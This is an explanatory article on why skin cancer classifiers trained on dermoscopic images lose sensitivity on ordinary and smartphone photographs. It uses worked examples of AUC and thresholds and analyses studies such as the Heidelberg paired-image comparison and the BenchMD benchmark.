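# Skin lesion classifiers moved between dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs

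## How does a dermoscopic image differ from a smartphone photograph?

Skin lesion classifiers are computer programs that estimate from a picture how likely a mole or other mark on the skin is to be cancer. These cancers are mainly melanoma, which is the deadliest, and basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, which are far more common. A classifier has to distinguish them from harmless lesions such as ordinary moles (nevi) and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are warty brown growths that usually appear later in life.

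Researchers have trained many skin lesion classifiers on dermoscopic images, which clinicians take through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light that reduces surface glare and shows structures below the skin surface. People who want to check a mole at home usually have only a phone. A close-up photograph is a picture of a lesion taken with any camera but without a dermatoscope, and a smartphone photograph is a close-up taken with a phone that has nothing attached to it. Most research uses close-ups that clinicians took, and a patient in a bathroom can get a very different picture from the one a clinician gets in an examination room with the same device.

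### What a dermatoscope does to the light

Some of the light that falls on dry skin reflects off the stratum corneum, the dead outermost layer. The rest enters the skin, scatters among cells and pigment, and comes out again. Only this scattered light carries information about what lies below the surface, and in an ordinary view the surface reflection obscures much of it.

The older way to remove surface glare is to press a glass plate against the skin with a fluid in between. *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions* explains that the fluid reduces reflection and makes the stratum corneum more transparent, so that pigment in the upper skin and the boundary with the layer beneath become clearer. Water, alcohol and oil all work, though ultrasound gel seems to work best. The other way uses polarised light. A filter over the lamp makes the light vibrate in one direction, and a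 filter over the lens, turned by 90 degrees, blocks light still vibrating in that direction, including the surface glare. Light scattered inside the skin no longer vibrates in a single direction, so part of it gets through. This crossed arrangement needs no fluid and is now the gold standard for most skin lesions, according to *Assessing Excessive Keratinization in Acral Areas through Dermatoscopy with Cross-Polarization and Parallel-Polarization*.

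Polarised and non-polarised dermoscopy show slightly different things. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Camaj Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends non-polarised light for shallow structures, such as the small white cysts of a seborrhoeic keratosis, and polarised light for blood vessels and collagen. Some devices can switch between the two, which makes a structure visible in only one mode appear and disappear.

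The rest of the dermatoscope keeps conditions constant. Magnification is usually tenfold. The lens touches the skin or sits less than two inches from it, so the distance varies little, and the built-in lamp lights the small field evenly.

A dermoscopic image shows clinicians a set of named structures with known associations. The best known is the pigment network, a mesh of thin brown lines that follows the folds between the epidermis and the dermis. Steppan and Hanke (2021), in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*, describe the seven-point checklist, a scoring scheme its developers tested on 117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi. Its three major signs are an atypical network, a blue-white haze and an atypical pattern of vessels. The minor signs include irregular streaks and dots, and areas where the lesion has regressed. In a close-up photograph, the pigment network mostly blurs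 into plain brown. The photograph still shows the outline, the overall colour, the surface texture and the skin around the lesion, some of which a dermatoscope's narrow field cuts off.

Dermoscopic images also differ from one another. Pietkiewicz, Koper and colleagues (2026), in *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, photographed 61 lesions through four to seven commercial dermatoscopes each, always on the same iPhone 6. They asked 20 dermatoscopists to rate how well certain structures showed, such as shiny white lines. The estimated chance of a high rating was 60.5% for the best device and 13.9% for the worst. The raters knew which structure to look for and made no diagnoses, so the result concerns only visibility. Even so, a classifier used only on dermoscopic images can evidently face a large change in equipment. Technique also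 varies, and Camaj Deda and colleagues cite a finding that up to 36% of the dermoscopic images that general practitioners took in everyday practice were of poor quality.

Dermoscopic images are easy to tell apart from other clinical photographs. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) separated dermoscopic images from the close-ups and wider views stored with them in clinic archives. They trained a neural network on 1,501 hand-labelled images, and it sorted new images with 98.68% accuracy.

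A phone can take dermoscopic images as well as ordinary photographs. Dermatologists took some of the dermoscopic images in the *DERM12345* collection with an iPhone 5 and an iPhone 7 fitted with a clip-on dermatoscope.

### From skin to file on a phone

Without the attachment, the light may come from a ceiling lamp, a window or the phone's flash. These sources differ in colour and direction, and each can leave a bright patch of glare on the lesion. The distance also varies, so the phone may be too close for the lens to focus or so far away that the lesion covers few pixels. Tilting the phone makes a round lesion look oval and throws part of it out of focus, which is why Camaj Deda and colleagues want the camera at 90 degrees to the skin.

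The phone then adjusts several settings automatically. Autofocus moves the lens to the position where some patch of the frame is sharpest. On smooth skin with a faint lesion, that patch may be a hair or the table behind the arm. Camaj Deda and colleagues advise tapping the lesion on the screen to focus on it. Automatic exposure brings the overall brightness of the image close to a preset middle value, so a white sheet in the frame makes the skin look darker and a dark background makes it look lighter.

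White balance, the correction for the colour of the lamp, is difficult because the software has to estimate that colour from the picture itself. The simplest method assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. When pink skin fills the frame, that assumption is wrong, and the correction removes some of the skin's redness. Phones use more elaborate estimates, but a reddish lamp and reddish skin can still look the same in the picture.

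The phone then processes the image. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, so software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points. Many phones also merge several exposures to keep detail in very bright and very dark areas, which is called high dynamic range (HDR). Noise reduction removes random speckle and some faint real texture. Sharpening raises the contrast along edges, which can make a fuzzy lesion border look crisp. Finally, compression to the common JPEG format divides the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards fine variation within each block, usually more in colour than in brightness. A messaging service may shrink and compress the picture again.

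Users can prevent some of the phone's automatic adjustments, though hardly anyone who photographs a mole at home does. Pietkiewicz and colleagues locked focus and exposure before each picture, fixed the white balance and turned off HDR so that these adjustments would not affect their comparison of dermatoscopes.

A clinic close-up from a professional camera is optically similar to a phone photograph but closer to dermoscopy in consistency. A macro lens gives a sharp, fairly large view of the lesion, a flash on the lens can overpower the room light, and trained staff can follow a checklist for background, angle, focus and scale, like the one Camaj Deda and colleagues supply. But an ordinary flash does not remove the surface reflection, and the structures below the surface stay mostly hidden. Collections of "clinical images" often mix professional camera and phone pictures. SD-198, a public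 set of 6,584 close-ups, contains pictures from digital cameras and mobile phones, as Goyal, Knackstedt and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Classification for Diagnosis of Skin Cancer*. A good result on such a set does not show how well a classifier would do on phone pictures alone.

### From pixels to a malignancy score

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Developers adjust a network's settings over many labelled examples until its output matches the known diagnoses. For example, the image part of the classifier in *GAMF-Net* (Zhuo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) first shrinks a smartphone photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. An 18-layer network reduces these to 512 numbers, called features, which summarise patterns of edge,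 colour and texture. A last step turns the features into six raw scores, one per diagnosis. A standard function called softmax can convert such scores into values between zero and one that add up to one, and the sum of the values for the malignant diagnoses can serve as the malignancy score.

After the image is shrunk, a lesion that spans a fifth of the frame's width is about 45 pixels wide, however many megapixels the phone has, unless somebody crops the picture first. The classifier's features are whatever patterns separated the diagnoses in the training images. If some of them depend on the pigment network, the classifier has little to use in a photograph where that network isn't visible, but it will still return a score. Steppan and Hanke warn that neural networks can be both wrong and highly confident on images produced by a different process than their training data.

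### Ten lesions and four measures

The classifier labels a lesion malignant if its score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that it labels malignant at that threshold, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign. The table gives invented scores for five malignant and five benign lesions.

| Lesion | Diagnosis | Original score | Score after a fall of 0.20 |
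|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B | malignant | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| C | malignant | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| D | malignant | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| E | malignant | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F | benign | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| G | benign | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| H | benign | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| I | benign | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| J | benign | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier originally flags A to D and misses E, so its sensitivity is 80%. It clears G to J but wrongly flags F, so its specificity is also 80%.

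AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and calculating it requires no threshold. Five malignant and five benign lesions make 25 pairs. Malignant lesions A, B, C and D each outscore all five benign lesions, and E outscores three, so the malignant lesion scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs and the AUC is 0.92.

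Suppose a new camera lowers every score by 0.20. The order of the lesions does not change, so the AUC is still 0.92. But only A and B remain above 0.50, so sensitivity drops from 80% to 40% and specificity rises to 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 restores both to 80%.

A different failure would lower only lesion D's score, from 0.60 to 0.20, perhaps because glare hid the decisive part of the lesion. D would then rank below every benign lesion, and AUC would fall to 0.72 and sensitivity to 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would bring sensitivity back to 80% but reduce specificity to 60%. No threshold would restore the original performance, because the classifier would have lost part of its ability to tell the lesions apart.

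Someone who knows only the AUC can miss a large drop in sensitivity that would matter a great deal to patients. Low sensitivity at a fixed threshold, though, may only mean that the threshold is in the wrong place.

### Acquisition shift and case-mix shift

The ten lesions stayed the same while their scores changed. This is pure acquisition shift, a change in how images are made between training and use while the lesions and diagnoses stay the same. The term comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), whose example is a move from a stronger brain scanner to a weaker one. A case-mix shift is a change in which patients and diseases appear, and roughly covers what the paper divides into population shift (different patients) and prevalence shift (different proportions of disease).

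The mix of cases can change a classifier's specificity and AUC even when the classifier and the photography stay the same. If five obviously harmless spots, each with a score of 0.10, are added to the original ten lesions, specificity rises from 80% to 90% and AUC from 0.92 to 0.96. A classifier moved from a specialist clinic to the general public could score better for this reason, or it could score worse if the public has conditions that were absent from its training data.

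Case mix also depends on how researchers obtain their diagnoses. Castro and colleagues give skin lesions as an example. Doctors biopsy a lesion only if it looks suspicious under dermoscopy, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Biopsy gives the most reliable diagnosis, but requiring it skews the collection toward hard cases.

The two shifts can be hard to tell apart from the scores alone. If the average score in a clinic falls, the cause may be the new phone or a drop in the proportion of patients with cancer. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, stress that simply recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence but can do serious harm when the images have changed. They studied chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, not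 skin. In their mammography test, with 250 examinations, a detector that compared only the model's outputs caught 25% of scanner changes. All but one of the detectors that compared image features caught at least 80%.

The cleanest way to hold case mix constant is to use paired images, a dermoscopic image and a close-up photograph of the same lesion.

### The image collections

A few public collections supply most of the evidence. HAM10000 is a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions from a referral hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The images span 20 years and several devices, polarised and non-polarised, and the oldest are scans of photographic slides. Tschandl and colleagues cleaned the set by removing images that were out of focus or spoiled by gel bubbles and correcting dark or discoloured ones by hand. They also left out lesions without pigment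 and those on nails and mucous membranes.

*BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) is a deliberately messier collection of 19,424 dermoscopic images, gathered from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona between 2010 and 2016. It includes lesions on nails and mucosa, and some too large for the dermatoscope's aperture.

Both sets are part of the ISIC Archive, the public repository of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which also runs classifier competitions. The 25,331 training images of its 2019 competition combine HAM10000, BCN20000 and a third source, so "ISIC images" are not an independent test for a classifier trained on HAM10000. For years, almost all of the archive's images were dermoscopic. The exception is the 2024 competition set, which has 401,059 images according to *Advances in computer vision and deep learning-facilitated early detection of melanoma*. These are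 small crops from whole-body photographs, and *The SLICE-3D dataset*, which describes them, reports that their optical resolution is close to that of smartphone images.

The main smartphone collection is *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), which contains 2,298 photographs of 1,641 lesions from a free treatment programme in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Clinical teams, not patients, took the photographs during appointments, using various phones. The app they used allowed cropping, and reviewers deleted photographs in which they could not make out the lesion.

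The patients in PAD-UFES-20 differ from those in HAM10000 at least as much as the cameras do. Their average age is about 60, and many are or were farm workers with long exposure to the sun. Only 52 photographs (2%) show melanoma, compared with 11% of the images in HAM10000, while 845 show basal cell carcinoma. Moving a classifier from HAM10000 to PAD-UFES-20 therefore involves both an acquisition shift and a large case-mix shift, and the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

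Photographs taken by the public are scarcer with diagnoses attached. Petrie, Samatham and colleagues (2025) released 27,499 pictures of moles that participants took with their own phones, described in *New Release of User-Captured Images from the Oregon Health & Science University*. The pictures come without diagnoses, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity.

The largest of these sources for paired images is *MILK10k* (2025), which has a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions from five centres. Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS* is another paired set. Clinicians had biopsied or excised 95.7% of the lesions in MILK10k, so suspicious cases dominate. Some of its dermoscopic images were already in the ISIC Archive, which lists their identifiers, so researchers can exclude lesions that were used to train a classifier.

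In *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, Müller, Wolber and colleagues (2026) used 1,567 of the MILK10k pairs to compare how well people diagnose lesions from each kind of image. Their 283 readers, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees, diagnosed each lesion from one image before they saw the other. They reached a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 66.8% from the dermoscopic image alone, compared with 74.2% and 71.9% from the close-up alone. Dermoscopy helped readers at every level of expertise recognise melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, but readers recognised nevi more often in the close-ups. Across all diagnoses, only readers in the top third of the expertise scale were more accurate with dermoscopic images; the others were about equally accurate with both.

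## What happens when a classifier trained on dermoscopy is given ordinary photographs?

In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) compared one network's scores on dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs of the same 350 lesions. The network missed more than three times as many cancers in the photographs as in the dermoscopic images.

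### The same 350 lesions with and without a dermatoscope

The network was Moleanalyzer pro, which the German company FotoFinder sells in Europe as an approved medical device. It was trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, 29,466 of them of malignant lesions. It gives each image a malignancy score between 0 and 1 and labels anything above 0.5 malignant. An earlier study, *Man against machine reloaded*, compared it with 96 dermatologists on 100 cases. The dermatologists later saw close-ups and case notes as well, but the network was given only dermoscopic images.

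Vollmer and colleagues took images of 350 lesions from the database of the university dermatology department in Heidelberg. Staff there had photographed each lesion with and without a dermatoscope during routine care between 2014 and 2024, and none of the lesions was in the network's training set. The malignant group of 195 includes some precancerous lesions, and the benign group has 155. Pathologists had examined tissue from 321 of the lesions. For the other 29, three specialists had agreed on the diagnosis, and nothing unexpected had appeared in at least two years of follow-up. The researchers cropped the close-ups to remove distractions such as dark corners and pen marks on the skin, and the software shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels.

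The pairing rules out case mix as an explanation, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the dermatoscope's optics. The two images of a lesion can also differ in scale, rotation and stray objects in the frame.

| | Dermoscopic images, threshold 0.5 | Close-ups, threshold 0.5 | Close-ups, threshold 0.310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, of 195 | 23 | 77 | 59 |
| False alarms, of 155 | 48 | 32 | 39 |
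| Sensitivity | 88.2% | 60.5% | 69.7% |
| Specificity | 69.0% | 79.4% | 74.8% |

At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, switching from dermoscopic images to close-ups added 54 missed cancers and removed 16 false alarms. AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.780, which means the network ranked about 22% of malignant-benign pairs in the wrong order, up from about 13%. The paper's confidence intervals for both AUCs are less than 0.02 wide, which is too narrow for 350 lesions. A standard formula gives intervals of roughly 0.83 to 0.90 for the dermoscopic images and 0.73 to 0.83 for the close-ups. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

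The network did better with dermoscopic images overall, but it classified 38 lesions correctly only from the close-up photograph, compared with 76 only from the dermoscopic image. It classified 203 correctly from both images and 33 incorrectly from both.

Overall accuracy fell from 79.7% to 68.9%, but it is a poor guide here because more than half of the lesions were malignant. If the same sensitivities and specificities applied to 1,000 lesions, of which 50 were cancers, the network would miss about 6 cancers and raise 294 false alarms with dermoscopic images, compared with about 20 missed cancers and 196 false alarms with close-ups. Its overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 78% even though it missed three times as many cancers.

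When the network cleared a lesion as benign, it was wrong more often with close-up photographs than with dermoscopic images. Of the 130 lesions it cleared from dermoscopic images, 23 (18%) were malignant, compared with 77 of the 200 (39%) it cleared from close-ups. Both shares would be much lower in a population with less cancer, but in the example of 1,000 lesions the close-up all-clear would still be wrong nearly three times as often. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that the higher specificity could make photographs useful for sorting out clearly benign lesions, but their counts are a reason not to use this network that way.

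### How many of the missed cancers a lower threshold recovers

Scores were generally lower for close-ups than for dermoscopic images, in both malignant and benign lesions, which explains why sensitivity fell while specificity rose. A uniform fall in scores, as in the invented example of the ten lesions, would have left AUC at 0.866. AUC dropped to 0.780, so the photographs also changed how the classifier ranked the lesions.

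Vollmer and colleagues lowered the threshold for the close-ups from 0.5 to 0.310 to see how much a better threshold could help. This reduced missed cancers from 77 to 59, eliminating one third of the 54 extra misses, but raised false alarms from 32 to 39.

That third depends on how many false alarms one accepts. At the new threshold, the close-ups still produced nine fewer false alarms than the dermoscopic images had. Lowering the threshold further, until the two counts matched, would catch more cancers.

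The researchers call 0.310 the Youden-optimised threshold, meaning the one with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The paper mentions no separate set of lesions for choosing it, so they probably chose it using the same 350 close-ups on which they measured its effect. If so, no other threshold on these photographs can give a sum above 144.6 percentage points. At 69.0% specificity, which the network had on the dermoscopic images, its sensitivity on the close-ups could then be at most about 75.5%, or 147 of the 195 cancers. It would still miss at least 48, compared with 23 from the dermoscopic images.

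With false alarms held equal, a new threshold could catch at most 29 of the 54 extra missed cancers. At least 25 would still be missed, because the network separates cancers from benign lesions less well in ordinary photographs than in dermoscopic images.

Choosing and testing the 0.310 threshold on the same lesions also overstates its performance, because the best threshold for one set of photographs reflects chance features of that set. It would probably do a little worse on new lesions. A clinic that wanted to use a lower threshold would have to choose it on some of its own photographs and test it on others.

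### Which cancers the network missed

The extra misses were spread over most kinds of cancer.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | Missed in dermoscopic images | Missed in close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 106 | 8 | 38 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 35 | 1 | 13 |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen disease (precancers and very early cancers) | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Melanoma that had spread to the skin | 19 | 10 | 10 |
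| Other rare cancers | 14 | 0 | 8 |

Melanoma accounts for 30 of the 54. The largest change was in superficial spreading melanoma, the most common type, which typically grows as a flat, irregular brown patch. The network caught all 25 of these in the dermoscopic images but missed 11 in the close-up photographs. It caught all 11 nodular melanomas under dermoscopy but missed three in the photographs. For lentigo maligna, an early melanoma of sun-damaged skin, it missed one of ten under dermoscopy and five of ten in the photographs.

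Vollmer and colleagues report that accuracy fell disproportionately for certain types of lesion that were scarce in the training set. The table supports this for the 14 rare cancers in the last row, where the network missed none under dermoscopy but more than half in photographs. But melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, which are not rare in a skin cancer collection, account for 42 of the 54 extra misses in photographs. The network did no worse in photographs on the 19 melanoma metastases, since it had already missed 10 of them under dermoscopy.

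Basal cell carcinoma is one of three diagnoses, along with dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless nodule) and benign growths of blood vessels, in which Vollmer and colleagues did not see the general fall in scores. Yet 12 more basal cell carcinomas fell below the threshold. The photographs seem to have spread these tumours' scores more widely without lowering most of them, and lowering the threshold is a crude way to correct that.

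Among the benign lesions, using close-up photographs most clearly reduced errors on nevi (ordinary moles and related lesions). The network wrongly flagged 17 of 77 nevi in the dermoscopic images and 10 in the close-ups. It was already often wrong about other benign lesions under dermoscopy, flagging 13 of the 27 vascular growths and 10 of the 27 seborrhoeic keratoses and sun spots.

The pattern was the same for pigmented lesions alone, which are the lesions most dermoscopic classifiers mainly assess. Sensitivity fell from 92.5% to 65.6%, and specificity rose from 78.5% to 84.8%.

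### Who took the photographs

Clinicians, not patients, took all 350 close-ups, most with digital single-lens reflex cameras and only 39 with smartphones. The study describes its equipment as various camera and dermatoscope setups with polarised light, but doesn't make clear whether that applies to the close-ups. If it does, some of them lacked the surface glare that a phone user would have to deal with.

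For the phone photographs alone, the paper reports a sensitivity of 65.2% (15 of 23 cancers, confidence interval 45% to 81%) and a specificity of 100%. With the other cameras, the network detected 59.9% of cancers. There is no sign that using phones lowered sensitivity, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule it out.

The 100% specificity is less reliable. It matches 14 benign lesions, all correctly classified, but adding the 23 cancers accounts for only 37 of the 39 photographs. The rates for the other cameras imply that 16 benign lesions were photographed with phones and that the network flagged two of them, for a specificity of about 88%. Vollmer and colleagues suggested that the 100% might mean poorer images lower the network's scores. Two flagged lesions are enough to weaken that interpretation, which was already a guess because there were so few photographs.

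The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They picked the cases for convenience from one hospital, and most patients had light skin. They tested one product with one network design, Inception v4, which is old by the standards of the field. The task was also easier than it would be in an app, because hospital staff had framed the lesion and a researcher had cropped the picture.

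Three of the seven authors had received fees or travel money from companies that make skin imaging devices, and all three had received some from FotoFinder. The main result reflects poorly on FotoFinder's network, so the money seems unlikely to have produced it. The paper's recommendation is closer to the companies' interests, because it calls affordable digital dermoscopy outside specialist clinics critical and these companies sell dermoscopy equipment. The counts support the claim that this network works better on dermoscopic images than on photographs, but they don't show that buying dermatoscopes would work better than training a network on photographs, because the study didn't include a network trained that way.

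### A dermoscopy-trained network that matched dermatologists

A 2019 German study in the *European Journal of Cancer* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Titus Brinker and colleagues trained a network only on dermoscopic images of melanomas and nevi, tested it on 100 close-up photographs, and reported that it performed on par with 145 dermatologists. Vollmer and colleagues give its sensitivity as 89.4% and its specificity as 68.2%. Young and colleagues also found that a model trained only on dermoscopy matched dermatologists on photographs.

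The dermatologists' results in this comparison come from *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019), which used 20 melanomas and 80 nevi drawn at random from MED-NODE, a public collection of close-ups. Dermatologists, most of them at university hospitals and more than half still in training, looked at each image on a desktop screen and chose between treating or biopsying the lesion and reassuring the patient. The 145 who completed the close-up test averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 64.4% specificity. The network's higher specificity means about three fewer false alarms among the 80 nevi.

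This does not contradict the Heidelberg result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Vollmer and colleagues compared a network's performance on photographs with its performance on dermoscopic images of the same lesions, whereas Brinker's group compared a network with doctors looking at the same photographs. A network can perform much worse without dermoscopy and still match doctors, who also perform worse without it. In the study by Müller and colleagues, readers saw both images of each lesion, and their sensitivity was about 11 percentage points lower with close-ups than with dermoscopic images. The size of the drop for Brinker's network is unknown, because MED-NODE supplied no dermoscopic images of the same 100 lesions.

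The threshold probably matters as well. With 20 melanomas, a single run of a network at one cut-off can only have a sensitivity that is a multiple of 5%, so the figure of 89.4% must have come from something else. It is exactly the dermatologists' average, which suggests that Brinker's group compared specificities at the point where the network's sensitivity equalled the doctors'. This comparison fairly measures how well the network ranks lesions, but it hides any general fall in scores. An app has to use a threshold fixed beforehand, so its results would not be corrected for such a fall.

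The test set also seems to have been easy. The same benchmark included 100 dermoscopic images of other lesions, on which 157 dermatologists had a sensitivity of only 74.1% and a specificity of 60.0%. Dermatologists did much better without a dermatoscope than with one, which goes against most of what is known about dermoscopy. Brinker and colleagues conclude that performance depends largely on which images are in the test. In the close-up set, experts had declared all 80 nevi benign without a biopsy, so it probably contained few moles that had worried a doctor enough to remove them. In Heidelberg, pathologists had examined 56 of the 77 nevi, and the group included blue, Spitz and dysplastic nevi, which can closely resemble melanoma.

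Leaving out carcinomas and rare tumours makes the task simpler but doesn't eliminate the loss of sensitivity. Among the melanomas and nevi in the Heidelberg study, sensitivity fell from 92.5% to 64.2% when the network was given close-ups instead of dermoscopic images, while specificity rose from 77.9% to 87.0%.

Twenty melanomas is a very small sample. Detecting one more or one fewer changes the measured sensitivity by five percentage points, and a network that caught 18 of 20 could have a true sensitivity anywhere between about 70% and 97%. The Heidelberg study had 106 melanomas, each with two images, and provides much stronger evidence of how much performance is lost when the image type changes.

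### From one public collection to another

Most researchers lack paired images, so they train a classifier on one public collection and test it on another. Many studies evaluate a model only on images from a single source, a practice that *Contrastive Meta Domain Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) criticises.

For *BenchMD*, a benchmark covering seven kinds of medical data, Wantlin, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on dermoscopic images labelled as BCN20000, the Barcelona collection. They then tested the networks, without further training, on HAM10000, which is also dermoscopic, and on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs taken by clinical teams in Brazil. The networks sorted images into five groups: melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma combined with its precursors, and everything else.

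Wantlin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each of the five groups and averaged them. Each group's AUC is the chance that a random lesion from the group gets a higher score for that group than a random lesion from outside it. Random guessing would give an average of 0.5.

They compared five ways of preparing a network before the main training. One network started from random settings. Another had first learned to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The other three had first trained on the dermoscopic images without their diagnoses, each by a different method. In masked autoencoding, the software hides three quarters of each image and the network learns to fill in the missing parts. e-Mix and ShED use tasks with blended or shuffled pieces of images. The table gives the AUCs after training on all the labelled images.

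| Preparation | Training source (dermoscopic) | HAM10000 (dermoscopic) | PAD-UFES-20 (smartphone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.827 | 0.596 |
| e-Mix | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.598 |
| ShED | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.656 |
| Masked autoencoding | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.794 |
| ImageNet | 0.996 | 0.877 | 0.660 |

All five networks did far worse on the smartphone photographs than on either dermoscopic set. Four of them scored between 0.59 and 0.66, not far above guessing.

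The HAM10000 results probably can't show how little is lost when a network moves to another country but stays with dermoscopy. Wantlin and colleagues list 25,331 images in their training source, but BCN20000 has only 19,424. The larger figure is exactly the size of the ISIC 2019 competition set, which contains HAM10000. If they used that set, the networks had already seen many of the HAM10000 test images during training, and the high scores in the middle column are weak evidence of performance on new dermoscopic images. The scores on the source are also inflated, because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on the source's validation images and then reported its score on those same images.

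Neither problem affects the smartphone column, since PAD-UFES-20 is not part of the competition set. But its test portion is small, with 459 photographs, only 10 of which show melanoma. The average gives each group equal weight, so those 10 photographs determine a fifth of the result.

The drop from the first column to the last is between 0.19 and 0.40, compared with 0.09 in the Heidelberg study. The two are not directly comparable because Moleanalyzer pro only classified lesions as benign or malignant and was trained on more than six times as many images. The move to PAD-UFES-20 also greatly changes the case mix, so the cameras may not explain all of the larger drop.

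The benchmark does show that a high score on dermoscopic images is a poor predictor of the score on smartphone photographs. The network without any preparation scored highest on the dermoscopic images and lowest on the photographs. The one prepared by masked autoencoding came third on the dermoscopic images and was clearly the best on the photographs. The contrast was sharper in separate training runs with fewer labels. With only 64 labelled images per group, the unprepared network scored 0.997 on dermoscopic images and 0.585 on photographs, while the masked-autoencoding network scored 0.777 and 0.752.

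### Would a classifier trained on photographs do better?

Vollmer and colleagues think dermoscopic images are better for training than ordinary photographs. In their view, a network trained on detailed images can apply what it has learned to less detailed ones, whereas a network trained on less detailed images gains little when given more detailed ones. They draw on other groups' work for this, since their own study involved a single network trained only on dermoscopy.

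Oyedeji (2024), in *Clinical and dermoscopy image-based deep learning models for skin lesion diagnosis*, came to the opposite conclusion. He trained four existing network designs on dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 and on smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, then tested them on outside images of both kinds. The models trained on photographs performed better on the outside photographs, as expected, but also on the outside dermoscopic images.

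The second finding is surprising, especially as PAD-UFES-20 has less than a tenth as many images as the ISIC 2019 set. This may be because phone pictures vary so much in light, distance and focus that a network can't rely on any particular look. But the two training collections also differ in patients and diagnoses, and any of these differences could have favoured one set of models on the outside images. A cleaner experiment would use paired dermoscopic and close-up images of the same lesions, train one network on each kind, and test both networks on both kinds.

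## Does the classifier fail because the images are unfamiliar or because they show less?

Moleanalyzer pro separated cancers from benign lesions less well in close-up photographs than in dermoscopic images, for two possible reasons. Photographs show less detail, and if the pigment network isn't visible in one, training can't recover it. Photographs also look unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so it may misclassify lesions even when the relevant signs are visible. Training on photographs can correct only the second problem.

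### Four combinations of training and testing

Separating the two causes requires two classifiers, one trained on dermoscopic images and one on photographs, each tested on both kinds of image. The AUCs in this table are invented.

| | Tested on dermoscopic images | Tested on close-up photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dermoscopic images | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Trained on close-up photographs | 0.70 | 0.84 |

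The dermoscopy-trained classifier's score falls by 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75, when it is tested on photographs. A classifier trained on photographs scores 0.84 on the same pictures, so they contain enough information for a score of at least 0.84. Lost information therefore accounts for at most 0.06 of the drop, and unfamiliarity for at least 0.09.

The photograph-trained classifier's score falls from 0.84 on photographs to 0.70 on dermoscopic images, even though dermoscopic images show more, so unfamiliarity must be the cause. A classifier trained for dermoscopic images scores 0.90 on them, so the full loss from unfamiliarity is 0.20.

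These subtractions work only if the two classifiers have the same design, are trained on the same lesions and are tested on the same new lesions. Otherwise the gap between 0.90 and 0.84 might just reflect a larger training set. "Lost information" here means only the information that this design can use after training on this many examples. A classifier trained on far more photographs might close some of the gap.

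### Classifiers that stay with one kind of image

Researchers can estimate how much information photographs lose by training and testing one classifier on dermoscopic images and another on photographs. *Pay Less On Clinical Images* (2024) reports this comparison for two network designs. With both, average AUC was more than 7% higher for dermoscopic images, and average accuracy was 5% higher. But the tasks favoured dermoscopy because they were based on the seven-point checklist, whose signs doctors defined using a dermatoscope. A classifier can hardly find an atypical pigment network in a photograph that shows only plain brown. The gap could be smaller for diagnosing cancer.

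Rios-Duarte and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on a simpler task, telling melanomas from benign moles. According to Vollmer and colleagues, they trained one classifier on dermoscopic images, one on close-ups and one on pairs of both, then tested all three on the same 119 lesions. The AUC was 0.869 for the classifier trained on dermoscopic images, 0.822 for the one trained on pairs and 0.661 for the one trained on close-ups.

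The interpretation of these numbers depends on which image of each lesion the classifiers received in the test. Vollmer and colleagues report that the 119 lesions had images of both kinds, but not which kind each classifier received. Most likely each received the kind it had been trained on, in which case the gap of 0.208 between dermoscopic images and close-ups is an estimate of lost information. If all the classifiers had received photographs, the dermoscopy-trained one would have beaten the photograph-trained one on photographs by 0.208, which is hard to believe. If all had received dermoscopic images, the 0.661 would measure how well the photograph-trained classifier transfers to dermoscopy.

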